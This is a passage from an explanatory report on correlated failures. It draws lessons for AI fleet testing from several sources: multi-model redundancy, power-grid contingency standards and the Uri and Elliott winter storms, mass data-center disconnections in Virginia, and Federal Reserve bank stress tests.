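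Ordinary testing cannot measure how often very rare joint failures occur. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail. If two systems each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in ten billion. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 30 billion tests without a joint failure.

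A more practical experiment would put several models through the same simulated shocks and record how many fail in each. The tester would need many different shocks, not just many inputs from a single shock. Several copies of one model, run through the same shocks, would be the baseline. If four different models fail together almost as often as four copies of one model, using different models gives little protection against that kind of shock.

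### What a second model buys and what it costs

A second model protects well against problems specific to the first, such as a bad update or an outage at its developer. It can also catch unusual mistakes, as the voting experiments showed. It protects less when the task is hard or when both models learned the same error.

The benefit of splitting a fleet between two models depends on how often both fail on the same day. Suppose a company has 10,000 cars running model A, which fails everywhere on one day in 1,000. The company moves half the cars to model B, which is equally reliable. If the two models' bad days are unrelated, the whole fleet fails once in a million days, but half of it fails about once in 500 days. If harm grows with the square of the number of stopped cars, the split cuts expected harm by about half.

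If model B also fails on 60% of model A's bad days, expected harm falls by only 20%. If model B is also less reliable, failing on two days in 1,000, expected harm is 5% higher than with model A alone. A company therefore needs to know how reliable the second model is and how much its failures overlap with the first model's during a shock. Published benchmarks provide rough evidence about reliability but almost none about overlap.

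Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that AI has greatly reduced this cost. But running and testing every version still costs money, and someone must decide what happens when the versions disagree, since a car, for example, can't stop in traffic every time two models give different answers.

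Choosing a weaker model for variety can also lower quality. On the contest problems, the best single model, GPT-OSS, was right 98% of the time, and no combination beat it. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the OpenAI Codex programs in the main test failed, so adding programs from other tools could not have improved on them.

Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated job market where employers used models to rank applicants. Employers hired the best-qualified people when they used each developer's latest model, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly selected ones. But when 20 employers each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews from any employer, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unqualified,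 so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake.

Systems can differ in how they were developed as well as in which company they were bought from. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed by deliberately different methods. In theory, such programs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

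Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this idea to an AI system that writes code and another that checks it. Let b(x) be the chance that the first makes a certain kind of error on task x, and m(x) the chance that the second misses it. The probability that an error gets through is then

(mean of b) × (mean of m) + covariance of b and m.

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the writer makes them, and negative if the checker is strongest where the writer is weakest. For example, if the writer makes errors on only 1% of tasks and the checker misses errors only on a different 1%, the checker catches every error the writer makes.

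Ghanem points out that models from different vendors often learn from overlapping public data, so changing vendors may leave much of the covariance in place. A mathematical proof or an automatic tool that looks for crashes works differently from these models and is less likely to miss the same errors. However, each covers only certain kinds of fault, and neither can correct a wrong specification.

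Two models whose failures rarely overlap on ordinary tests can still fail together when someone searches for an attack that works on both, or when trading agents built on different models all decide to sell at once.

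## How power grid planners test for many plants failing in one storm

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. If a large power plant stops, other plants must replace its output almost at once or the failure can spread, so planners simulate equipment losses years in advance. These simulations work well for broken lines and stuck switches, but planners use a separate calculation to decide how many plants a region needs. For decades they assumed in that calculation that plants fail independently, and two winter storms showed that this assumption was badly wrong.

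### The N-1 rule and the listed combinations

In grid planning, a contingency is the loss of one or more pieces of equipment that the grid must withstand. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N pieces of equipment must keep working after losing any one of them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the rule into its standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can make those standards binding in the United States.

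The main standard, TPL-001, is NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*. Every year, planners set a computer model of their grid to an hour of peak demand, remove a line or a generator, and simulate what the automatic protection equipment would do without human operators. The grid passes if voltages stay within limits, no line carries more than its rated power, and the remaining generators stay synchronized. Planners repeat the simulation for an hour of low demand and with changes to some assumptions, such as the demand forecast. If the grid fails, they must write a plan to fix it.

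A grid with 10,000 pieces of equipment needs 10,000 such tests. Those pieces also form about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion trios, far too many to simulate, and most of them would fail together only by coincidence. TPL-001 therefore lists the kinds of combined failure that have a plausible cause.

| Category | What the grid loses |
|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing (the normal state) |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer or similar element |
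| P2 | Whatever a single fault inside a substation disconnects |
| P3 | A generator, then another element after operators have adjusted the grid |
| P4 | Whatever goes down when a circuit breaker sticks during a fault |
| P5 | Whatever goes down when a protective relay fails during a fault |
| P6 | Two elements other than generators, one after the other |
| P7 | Two lines on the same towers, or both halves of a direct-current line |

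P7 is the clearest case of a shared physical cause, because one falling tower can bring down both lines it carries. Two lines on separate routes rarely fail in the same minute.

Planners simulate only the events they expect to have the most severe effects, rather than every event in every category. They record the reasons for their choices and check with neighboring planners for events on adjacent grids that could affect their own. An event that nobody expects to be severe can therefore go untested.

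TPL-001 also lists extreme events, such as the loss of two generating stations because of a broken gas pipeline, a wildfire or severe weather. Another is a shutdown of nuclear plants that share a design problem, which is similar to many AI instances having the same flaw. Planners have a weaker obligation for these events. If a simulated one leads to cascading failures, they have to evaluate ways of making it less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to adopt any.

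### Ten plants and one cold snap

Planners separately estimate how often a region will run short of power. A common target in North America is a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. The traditional method gives each plant an outage rate, the share of time it is unexpectedly out of service, and combines the rates as if the plants failed independently.

Suppose a region has ten equal plants, each out 5% of the time, and needs six of them. It runs short when five or more are out. If the plants fail independently, the probability of that is the sum, for k from 5 to 10, of

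C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k plants out of ten. The sum is about 0.00006, or roughly half an hour a year.

Now suppose that 1% of hours are cold snaps, in which each plant has a 40% chance of failing. To keep the average at 5%, the chance in all other hours must be about 4.6%. Each plant's average failure rate is unchanged, but the region now runs short 0.37% of the time, about 58 times as often as before.

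| | All hours alike | With cold snaps | After winterizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a plant is out, cold snap | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that a plant is out, other hours | 5% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Chance of losing five or more | 0.00006 | 0.0037 | 0.00006 |
| Hours of shortage a year | 0.6 | 33 | 0.5 |

Nearly all of the 33 hours fall in cold snaps, when people most need heating. The example makes the region look more reliable than it would be, because it holds demand constant and real demand rises in the cold.

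The correlation between any two plants in this example is only 0.026, which would be hard to notice in the records of two plants. Yet to get back to a probability of 0.00006, the region would need 18 plants instead of ten if the new ones were equally vulnerable to cold. Winterizing the original ten, so that each fails in 10% of cold-snap hours instead of 40%, would achieve the same result. Operators of an AI fleet face a similar choice between adding backup copies that have the same weakness and removing that weakness from every copy.

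In *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America* (2018), Murphy, Apt, Moura and Sowell tested the assumption that power plants fail independently, using the outage records that generating companies filed with NERC for 2012 to 2015. In most regions, plants failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This evidence existed years before the worst of the winter storms.

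### Winter Storm Uri

Winter Storm Uri hit Texas and neighboring states in February 2021. Between 8 and 20 February, 1,045 generating units had a total of 4,124 breakdowns, losses of output or failures to start, according to Mayer Brown (2021), a law firm that summarized the official inquiry. For more than two days in a row, the Texas grid had an average of 34,000 MW out of service, nearly half of its highest winter demand that year. If 100 equal plants failed independently and each was out 5% of the time, the chance of losing even 30 at once would be about one in a million billion.

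Operators cut off 23,418 MW of demand to keep the whole grid from collapsing, which FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) calls the largest such cut in US history. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

The plants mainly had the cold in common, and many also burned gas. Utility Dive (2021) reports that 57% of the affected units were gas-fired and that most of those had trouble getting fuel. Gas wells and processing plants also froze, and some lost electricity when grid operators began cutting off customers. A test that removed one power plant at a time would have missed this feedback between the gas and electricity supplies, because every plant would still have had its gas.

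The inquiry also found that plants' own cold ratings were unreliable. According to FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*, 81% of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design temperature. A planner who simulated the storm with these ratings would have concluded that most of these units could keep running.

### Warnings before Uri, and Elliott after it

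Uri was the fourth storm in ten years in which unplanned cold-weather outages put the grid at risk, after 2011, 2014 and 2018, according to Utility Dive. More than 20 power plants in Texas still had no winter weather plan, which existing standards recommended but did not require.

After Uri, the inquiry called for binding rules. FERC approved two of them on 15 February 2024, three years after the blackouts, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*. A third, which requires owners of generating units to protect them against freezing, has gone through several versions. The latest dates from October 2025, according to Texas RE (2025), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas.

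The next big storm, Winter Storm Elliott, struck the eastern half of the country in December 2022, before the rules took effect. The joint FERC and NERC inquiry, published the following year, counted 1,702 generating units that broke down, lost output or failed to start. At the worst moment, about 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable. As in earlier storms, the causes were frozen equipment, missing fuel, and mechanical and electrical faults that became more common as the temperature fell. The inquiry called Elliott the fifth such event in eleven years.

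More megawatts were lost in Elliott than in Uri, but from a much bigger grid, and operators had to cut off far less demand. We therefore can't tell from the two storms whether plants became better or worse at coping with cold between 2021 and 2022. But the same causes produced a shared failure again less than two years after a disaster that was well known in the industry.

### Outage rates that depend on temperature

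The simplest correction to the shortage calculation is to replace each plant's single outage rate with a curve that gives a rate for every temperature. Planners then run the calculation hour by hour through many past years of weather, using the demand expected at each temperature. Plants in the model then tend to fail together on cold days, as they do in reality. The ten-plant example is a crude version of this method, with only two points on the curve.

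The calculation still treats the plants as independent at any given temperature. If each of ten plants has a 40% chance of failing in a cold-snap hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in that hour is about one in 10,000. If they all depend on one gas pipeline that fails 40% of the time in the cold, the chance is 40%. Each plant's curve would look the same in both cases, so planners also need to know which plants share a fuel supply, just as an AI company needs a map of its shared dependencies.

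### The extreme-temperature standard

The shortage calculation estimates how often a region will run out of power, but not whether its lines and substations can cope with a severe storm. In June 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a new standard for that. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) counts about 35 separate instructions in the order.

The result, TPL-008-1, is NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*. It divides the continent into zones, and the planners in each zone must agree on one extreme heat event and one extreme cold event, called benchmark events. They choose from at least 40 years of temperature data ending no more than five years before the selection. Each event must be among the zone's 20 most extreme, measured by the three-day average of the daily high or low.

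Planners then build a model of the grid during each event, with demand, power plants, lines and imports from other zones adjusted for the temperature. They use this model as the normal state (P0), so the failures they simulate happen during the storm. These failures include the loss of a single component (P1) and the loss of two lines on the same towers (P7). Planners also run a second version with at least one major assumption changed, such as how much power the plants can produce.

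If the grid fails the benchmark test with all the remaining equipment working, or after one further loss, planners must write a plan to fix the problem. The plan can't normally rely on cutting off customers during the benchmark event itself. It can after a further loss, but planners must document the alternatives they considered. If a failure involves two lines on one tower, or appears only in the second version of the model, planners need only evaluate and document possible actions, and only if the failure could spread.

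Requiring planners to use a real, severe event is a big improvement on letting each of them decide what counts as bad weather. But one of the 20 most extreme events in 40 years may not be very extreme. If all 20 came from separate cold spells, the mildest would be a storm that happens about once every two years. A 40-year record may also miss the rarest storms. A storm that strikes once a century, on average, has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from it.

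The result also depends heavily on how many plants the planners assume the cold will disable. The standard requires planners to adjust for temperature but doesn't specify by how much. A planner who trusted the design temperatures that proved wrong in Uri could easily pass the test even with a severe benchmark event.

NERC submitted the standard in December 2024, and FERC acted on it in a February 2025 order (FERC, 2025). Texas RE lists 1 April 2026 as the date it took effect. Planners have to complete the full assessment only once every five years, so the first complete results could still be years away. Texas RE (2026) also reports that a revised version of TPL-001 passed its final industry ballot in July 2026 and went to NERC's board.

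### Seventy data centers that left at once

Unlike the storms, which reduced supply, a fault in northern Virginia on the evening of 10 July 2024 reduced demand. The main source is NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published six months later.

At about 7 pm, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, because most such faults clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. There were six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

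Data centers protect their computers from such dips with batteries or flywheels, which take over instantly. Many also have a controller that counts the dips. If it counts three within a minute, it moves the whole data center to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand.

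*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centers were involved. The utility's own equipment did not disconnect any of them. For their owners, the protection had worked, because the computers kept running. A test of one data center would have given the same reassuring result.

Some data centers had large central batteries, some had small ones in each rack of computers, and some had flywheels connected to diesel engines. But the counting rule can run on both kinds of battery system, so the variety in equipment gave little protection against a setting that many sites shared. By NERC's timings, no more than four of the six dips fell within any one minute, so a data center set to disconnect at the fifth dip in a minute would not have done so under this rule.

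If every counter had been set to five, the sites would still have disconnected together in a longer series of faults. If different sites used different numbers, they would at least disconnect in smaller groups. The utility's settings also mattered, because its repeated attempts to reconnect the line caused the dips. NERC advised utilities to consider sensitive customers when they program those attempts.

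The grid had no serious trouble. Voltage and frequency rise when demand drops suddenly. In this case, frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, compared with the normal 60 Hz, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off some equipment.

TPL-001 already covered the initial event, since losing one line is an ordinary P1 contingency, but planners' models left out how customers would react to it. The standard requires a model of how demand responds to disturbances. However, it specifically mentions only electric motors, which were the main concern when it was written, and it lets planners use one combined model for all the demand in the system. Planners can therefore test every contingency on the list and still get the wrong answer if their simulation leaves out how equipment will respond.

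### The larger repeat in 2026

A similar event in February 2025 involved roughly 40 data centers and again about 1,500 MW. Then, at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another line in northern Virginia out of service, and about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) told the operating committee of PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, that this was the largest such event PJM had ever recorded.

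PJM describes data centers disconnecting from the grid in two waves. The first wave removed 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the voltage. The high voltage then caused a second group, with 1,099 MW of demand, to disconnect. A test that examined only each group's response to the original fault would have missed the second wave, because the first wave caused it by raising the voltage. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

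PJM has seen this before with wind and solar farms, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because their electronics had similarly sensitive settings. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the committee, said of the data centers, "we feel they are disconnecting too early".

Regulators had slowly begun to act before the July event. In April, NERC (2026) drafted an alert listing actions for grid companies to take while it wrote binding standards, and ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026) confirms that the alert went out. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit standards for data centers and similar customers by the end of the year. Until then, NERC's standards had not applied to those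 customers.

NERC (2026) sought comment on three new standards. They cover the studies and data needed before a data center connects to the grid, how it communicates with grid operators, and how its protection equipment coordinates with the grid's. The standards passed their final ballot in October, and Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November.

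The most direct remedy is a rule that makes data centers stay connected through brief dips. This first set of rules doesn't include one. PJM expects such a rule in 2027, three years after the first event.

The size threshold may also leave a gap, because a rule that applies to customers one at a time could miss a group of small ones with identical settings. The draft standards cover customers of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In July 2024, 70 data centers dropped about 1,500 MW, an average of 21 MW each. Some of them were probably larger than that, since a site may not drop all its demand and several buildings may share one connection.

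### What AI testers can borrow

AI companies could copy the structure of TPL-001 fairly easily. A robotaxi company might list 20 services its cars rely on, including each mobile network, each remote-assistance office and the power supply to each depot. It would simulate the loss of each service, then of any two that are physically linked, such as two in the same data center. As in TPL-008-1, each simulation would start from a severe background condition, such as the power cut that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. With five background conditions, the company would run 100 tests of single losses. Testing every possible pair would add only 950 more, so the company, unlike a grid planner, could run them all.

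A mandatory list is more useful than a recommended one, as the Texas plants without winter plans showed. It also states in advance which failures a company must fix and which it only has to study. Otherwise, a company that fails a test can dismiss the scenario afterward as unrealistic.

Grid planners also have information that AI testers lack. Plant owners have to give planners data for their grid models. After Winter Storm Uri, investigators could examine 4,124 failures across many rival companies. No public body collects comparable records of AI failures, and Waymo would not tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. An inquiry can improve the next test only if investigators can compel companies to answer.

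Even though the grid's inquiries had good data, the rules changed too slowly to prevent a repeat. Winter Storm Elliott came 22 months after Winter Storm Uri, and the largest Virginia event came two years after the first. AI fleets can grow much faster than a power grid, so regulators would probably need something like NERC's alerts, which can go out while the permanent rules are still being drafted.

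The 40 years of temperature data are harder to replace. Some shocks that hit AI fleets, such as storms, earthquakes and blackouts, have long records, but records of how the fleet responds go out of date much sooner. A gas plant that froze last winter will probably freeze at a similar temperature next winter unless someone insulates it, but a robotaxi or chatbot may have new software within weeks. TPL-001 generally lets planners reuse a study for up to five years if the grid has not changed materially. A company that updates its model every month could rarely meet that condition and would have to rerun its tests after each major update.

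Other shocks, such as several cloud companies failing at once, have hardly any record. Testers have to invent the scenario and decide how severe to make it, as bank regulators do when they design a hypothetical financial crisis.

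## How bank stress tests choose a crisis that hits every bank

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, invents a recession and calculates how much each large bank would lose in it. It ran the first of these tests in 2009, during a real banking crisis. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), by a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury at the time, describes that test as an improvised attempt to restore confidence in the banks. The test is now a routine part of regulation, and its results normally determine how much capital a bank must have. Capital is the funding that belongs to a bank's shareholders, so it absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything.

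### One recession for 32 banks

The Fed writes a "severely adverse" scenario, which sets the path of unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables over about two years. The banks supply data on their loans and investments. The Fed then applies the same scenario to every bank, using its own models rather than the banks', and projects each bank's losses and income for nine quarters (Federal Reserve, 2026).

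The Federal Reserve (2026) lists these main variables for the last two tests:

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| Three-month Treasury yield | down 4.3 points to 0.1% | down 3.6 points to 0.1% |
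| Ten-year Treasury yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
| Extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0% | up 4.7 points to 5.7% |

Unemployment peaks at 10% in both years, so it rises further when it starts lower. The Fed wants the test to be harder in good times, when banks tend to take more risks. But it is difficult to say which of these two recessions is worse, because shares and commercial property fall further in the 2026 scenario while the economy shrinks much less.

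In the 2026 test, the 32 banks lose about $708 billion, including $203 billion on credit cards. Their combined capital ratio (capital divided by assets, with riskier assets counting for more) falls from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering. Every bank stays above the legal minimum of 4.5%, and First Citizens comes closest, at 6.7%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, 17 of the 32 banks lose money before tax over the nine quarters. The scenario therefore hurts much of the industry at once, but not equally, since Charles Schwab loses 0.7% of its loans and Synchrony, a credit-card lender, loses 20.7%.

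Each bank's projected losses normally determine its "stress capital buffer", as Emirates 24/7's *What are the Fed’s bank stress tests and what’s new this year?* (2026) explains. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, and must be at least 2.5%. Capital One's ratio falls by 3.3 percentage points in the 2026 scenario. If its planned dividends equaled 0.4% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 3.7%, and it would need a capital ratio of at least 8.2% to avoid limits on dividends and share buybacks.

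The 2026 results will not change any bank's buffer, because the Fed voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it revised its models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented because he wanted the buffers to reflect the banks' latest risks. The banks' loans had grown by around 10% in 2025, mainly in credit cards and lending to businesses, so the older results were based on somewhat different loan portfolios.

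### Publishing the test in advance

Banks had complained for years that they could not see how the Fed arrived at its numbers. In December 2024, industry groups sued for more say in the test. In October 2025, the Fed issued two proposals, which Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm, summarized. In the first, the Fed asked for public comment on its models and its process for designing scenarios, and in the second, on the 2026 scenarios. The second drew only five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

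The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss. From 2028, it will also base each bank's capital buffer on the average of its last two results. Bao Yilong's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report on the vote, adds that the Fed expects buffers to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in the total capital banks need.

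Barr voted against the changes when the Fed proposed them. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that disclosure would let banks game the test and leave it "ossified". Suppose the Fed's model predicts a 2% loss on a certain kind of loan that would really lose 6% in a crisis. A bank that sees this can move $10 billion into those loans and hide $400 million of potential losses. If the model is public, every bank can do the same. The test would then push banks into the same loans, making their next crisis more of a shared failure than it would have been without the test.

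The case for disclosure is also reasonable, because outsiders can find errors in a published model and banks can plan their capital better if they know roughly what the test will require. AI developers face a similar choice over whether to publish their test questions. Publishing them improves scrutiny but lets companies train for the test. Publishing the method while keeping the scenario secret until the test would preserve some of the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy, but under the new rules the Fed will publish the scenarios for comment too.

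### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

A regulator who writes a scenario by hand may miss a combination of events that is just as plausible and does more damage. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) proposed defining a region of plausible scenarios and systematically searching it for the one that causes the largest loss.

Take a bank whose losses depend on a rise in unemployment, x, and a fall in house prices, y. Both are in standard deviations, so x = 2 means a rise that is twice the typical size. The bank loses $1 billion for each unit of either, which makes its total loss x + y. If r is the correlation between the two, the distance D of a scenario from normal conditions is given by

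D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

With r = 0, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. With a positive r, a scenario in which unemployment and house prices both get worse counts as closer to normal than a scenario in which only one does. For more than two factors, the formula uses the inverse of their covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how each pair moves together. Statisticians call D the Mahalanobis distance.

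The search looks for the largest x + y among all scenarios with D no greater than some limit k. A little algebra turns the formula into

D² = (x + y)² / (2 + 2r) + (x − y)² / (2 − 2r).

Any difference between x and y increases the distance without adding to the loss, so x and y are equal in the worst scenario. The worst loss is then k√(2 + 2r). For k = 3, that is $4.24 billion if the factors are uncorrelated and $5.69 billion if their correlation is 0.8.

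A hand-written scenario can do badly by comparison. The table shows three scenarios for the bank when r = 0.8.

| Scenario | x | y | Distance | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unemployment gets worse | 3 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| House prices fall as far as one would expect | 3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.40 |
| Worst case found by the search | 2.85 | 2.85 | 3.0 | 5.69 |

A severe rise in unemployment with no change in house prices is less plausible than the worst case and only about half as harmful. Breuer and colleagues also show that when a tester fixes only some factors, the most plausible choice is to set the others to their expected values given the fixed ones. In the middle row, this gives 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A tester who simulates a blackout but leaves traffic and the mobile network at their ordinary levels makes the mistake in the top row.

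Breuer and colleagues also fixed k itself instead of the probability covered, because in earlier searches adding irrelevant factors could make the worst loss bigger. With two normally distributed factors, a limit of k = 3 covers 98.9% of the probability. If the tester adds eight factors that have no effect on the bank and still wants to cover 98.9%, k has to rise to about 4.8. With uncorrelated factors, this raises the worst loss from $4.24 billion to about $6.8 billion.

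The method's main weakness is that it depends on past correlations, which often rise in a crisis. A tester who assumed a correlation of zero would report a worst loss of $4.24 billion, which would be a quarter too low if the correlation turned out to be 0.8. Extreme events are also more common in markets than a normal distribution predicts. Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2020) mention a partial remedy, which is to judge plausibility with a Student distribution fitted to past data, because it gives extreme events a higher probability.

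Cohort and colleagues consider the worst-loss search valid for managing a portfolio but poorly suited to clearing houses, which guarantee trades between many firms. This is probably in part because a scenario that ruins one member may enrich the member on the other side of the trade. Anyone searching for a shared failure has to decide what to maximize, such as the total loss, the number of banks that fail or the number of cars that stop. Different choices can lead to quite different scenarios.

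### Starting from the collapse

A reverse stress test starts from the bank's collapse and searches for scenarios that would cause it. Suppose the bank in the example collapses if it loses $6 billion. The most plausible way to reach that loss is x = 3 and y = 3. If unemployment and house prices are normally distributed and uncorrelated, this scenario's distance is 4.24 and the chance of losing $6 billion or more is about 1 in 90,000. At a correlation of 0.8, the most plausible scenario is the same, but its distance is 3.16 and the chance is about 1 in 1,300, so the bank's managers should worry about it much more.

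The same method can search for a shared failure. For example, one bank might fail when unemployment reaches x = 2.5 and another when house prices reach y = 2.5. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the nearest scenario that breaks one bank is at a distance of 2.5, and the nearest that breaks both is at 3.54. At a correlation of 0.8, the distance for both falls to 2.64, so a scenario that breaks both is almost as plausible as one that breaks either alone. A regulator who counted on one bank to take over the other would then have little protection.

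Banks often start with a question instead of a formula. SLR Consulting's *Climate scenarios* describes them asking what could "break the bank". A bank with $100 billion of long-term bonds and $15 billion of capital might start with the bonds. Their market value falls by roughly 6% for each percentage point that interest rates rise, so a rise of 2.5 points would wipe out the capital if the bank had to sell. The managers would then ask whether rates could rise that far and whether anything could force them to sell, since the bank might survive the rise if it could keep the bonds until they were repaid.

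The advantage over an ordinary stress test is that nobody has to guess the right crisis first. But the bank still has to imagine the ways it might collapse, and managers may be reluctant to conclude that a ruinous event is likely.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pass their test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against borrowers' defaults. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a stress test to set how much capital they needed. Both companies still had enough capital under that test in 2008, but the government took control of them that September and eventually put about $190 billion into them.

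In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen traced the failure to two problems in how the test handled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and the scenario's fall in house prices was too small. The scenario based its house price path on a 1980s slump in Texas and neighboring states, which was much milder than the national crash two decades later.

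The first of these problems would have been hard to see from the results. After 2002, mortgage lenders accepted borrowers with smaller deposits and less proof of income. A model fitted to older loans could keep predicting low losses each quarter while the loans got worse. The same kind of concept drift affected hospital and bank models during the pandemic, but in mortgage lending it went on for years.

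The episode also supports Barr's fear that a public test will stagnate, though a single case can't show that publication caused the stagnation. An earlier version of the study, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), describes the test as "complex and fully disclosed", yet nobody repaired it in time. The Fed revises its scenario every year, which the mortgage companies' regulator did not do. *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds* (Roland, 2015) reports that James McAndrews, then research director of the New York Fed, said the failure had lessons for bank stress tests.

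### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing rise in interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were close to zero. The Fed then raised rates quickly, and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose about 2.5 points, from about 1.5% at the end of 2021 to more than 4% in October 2022. A rise of that size would have used up all the capital of the bank in the example above. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Most of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

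Rising rates were a common shock. US banks had about $620 billion of unrealized losses on their bonds and similar securities at the end of 2022, and two more sizable banks, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed within two months. Yet the Fed's main scenarios in 2022 and 2023 did not include a rise in rates. They described deep recessions in which short-term rates stayed at or fell to nearly zero, as they usually do when a central bank tries to revive the economy. Falling rates make existing bonds more valuable, so these scenarios helped the banks that had the most to lose from rising rates.

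A better scenario alone would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, which had grown so recently that it was not due to be tested until 2024. The rules also let banks of its size leave unrealized bond losses out of their capital, and the Fed's test was not designed to measure how fast depositors might leave. The choice of scenario is a more serious criticism of the test as a check on the whole industry, because regulators could have tested how rising rates would affect all the large banks that took part.

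In 2024 the Fed ran extra scenarios with rising rates and more expensive deposits, but they had no effect on capital requirements. Rates still fall in the main test, and in the 2026 scenario the banks gain $42.6 billion from changes in the value of securities and related items that count toward their capital. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that the Fed was carrying out another review of the collapse more than two years after it happened.

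Defenders of the tests reply that banks have much more capital than before the 2008 crisis, and that capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. After the first test, regulators told ten of the 19 banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. The combined capital ratio of the banks in the current test was 12.4% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*. Orrick's *Fed’s Barr calls for preserving ‘dynamism’ and ‘credibility’ in bank stress testing* (2025) reports that Barr credits the tests with part of the increase in capital.

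This is a good argument for having the tests, although international rules adopted after the crisis also forced banks to raise capital, and the two effects are hard to separate. It is a weaker argument for relying on one scenario. Silicon Valley Bank reported a capital ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, close to the average for large banks today. The ratio looked healthy because it left out the losses that destroyed the bank.

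Barr has suggested separating the capital buffer from the stress test. In the report by Bao, former Fed official Christopher Appel similarly argues that the Fed should use the test as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. A test that decides how much a bank can pay its shareholders has to be stable and open to challenge, or the banks will sue, while a search for hidden weaknesses works better if the scenarios change often and surprise the banks. Running both tests would cost more, but regulators could try several unusual crises each year without defending each one as the right basis for capital.

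### Firms that all plan to sell at once

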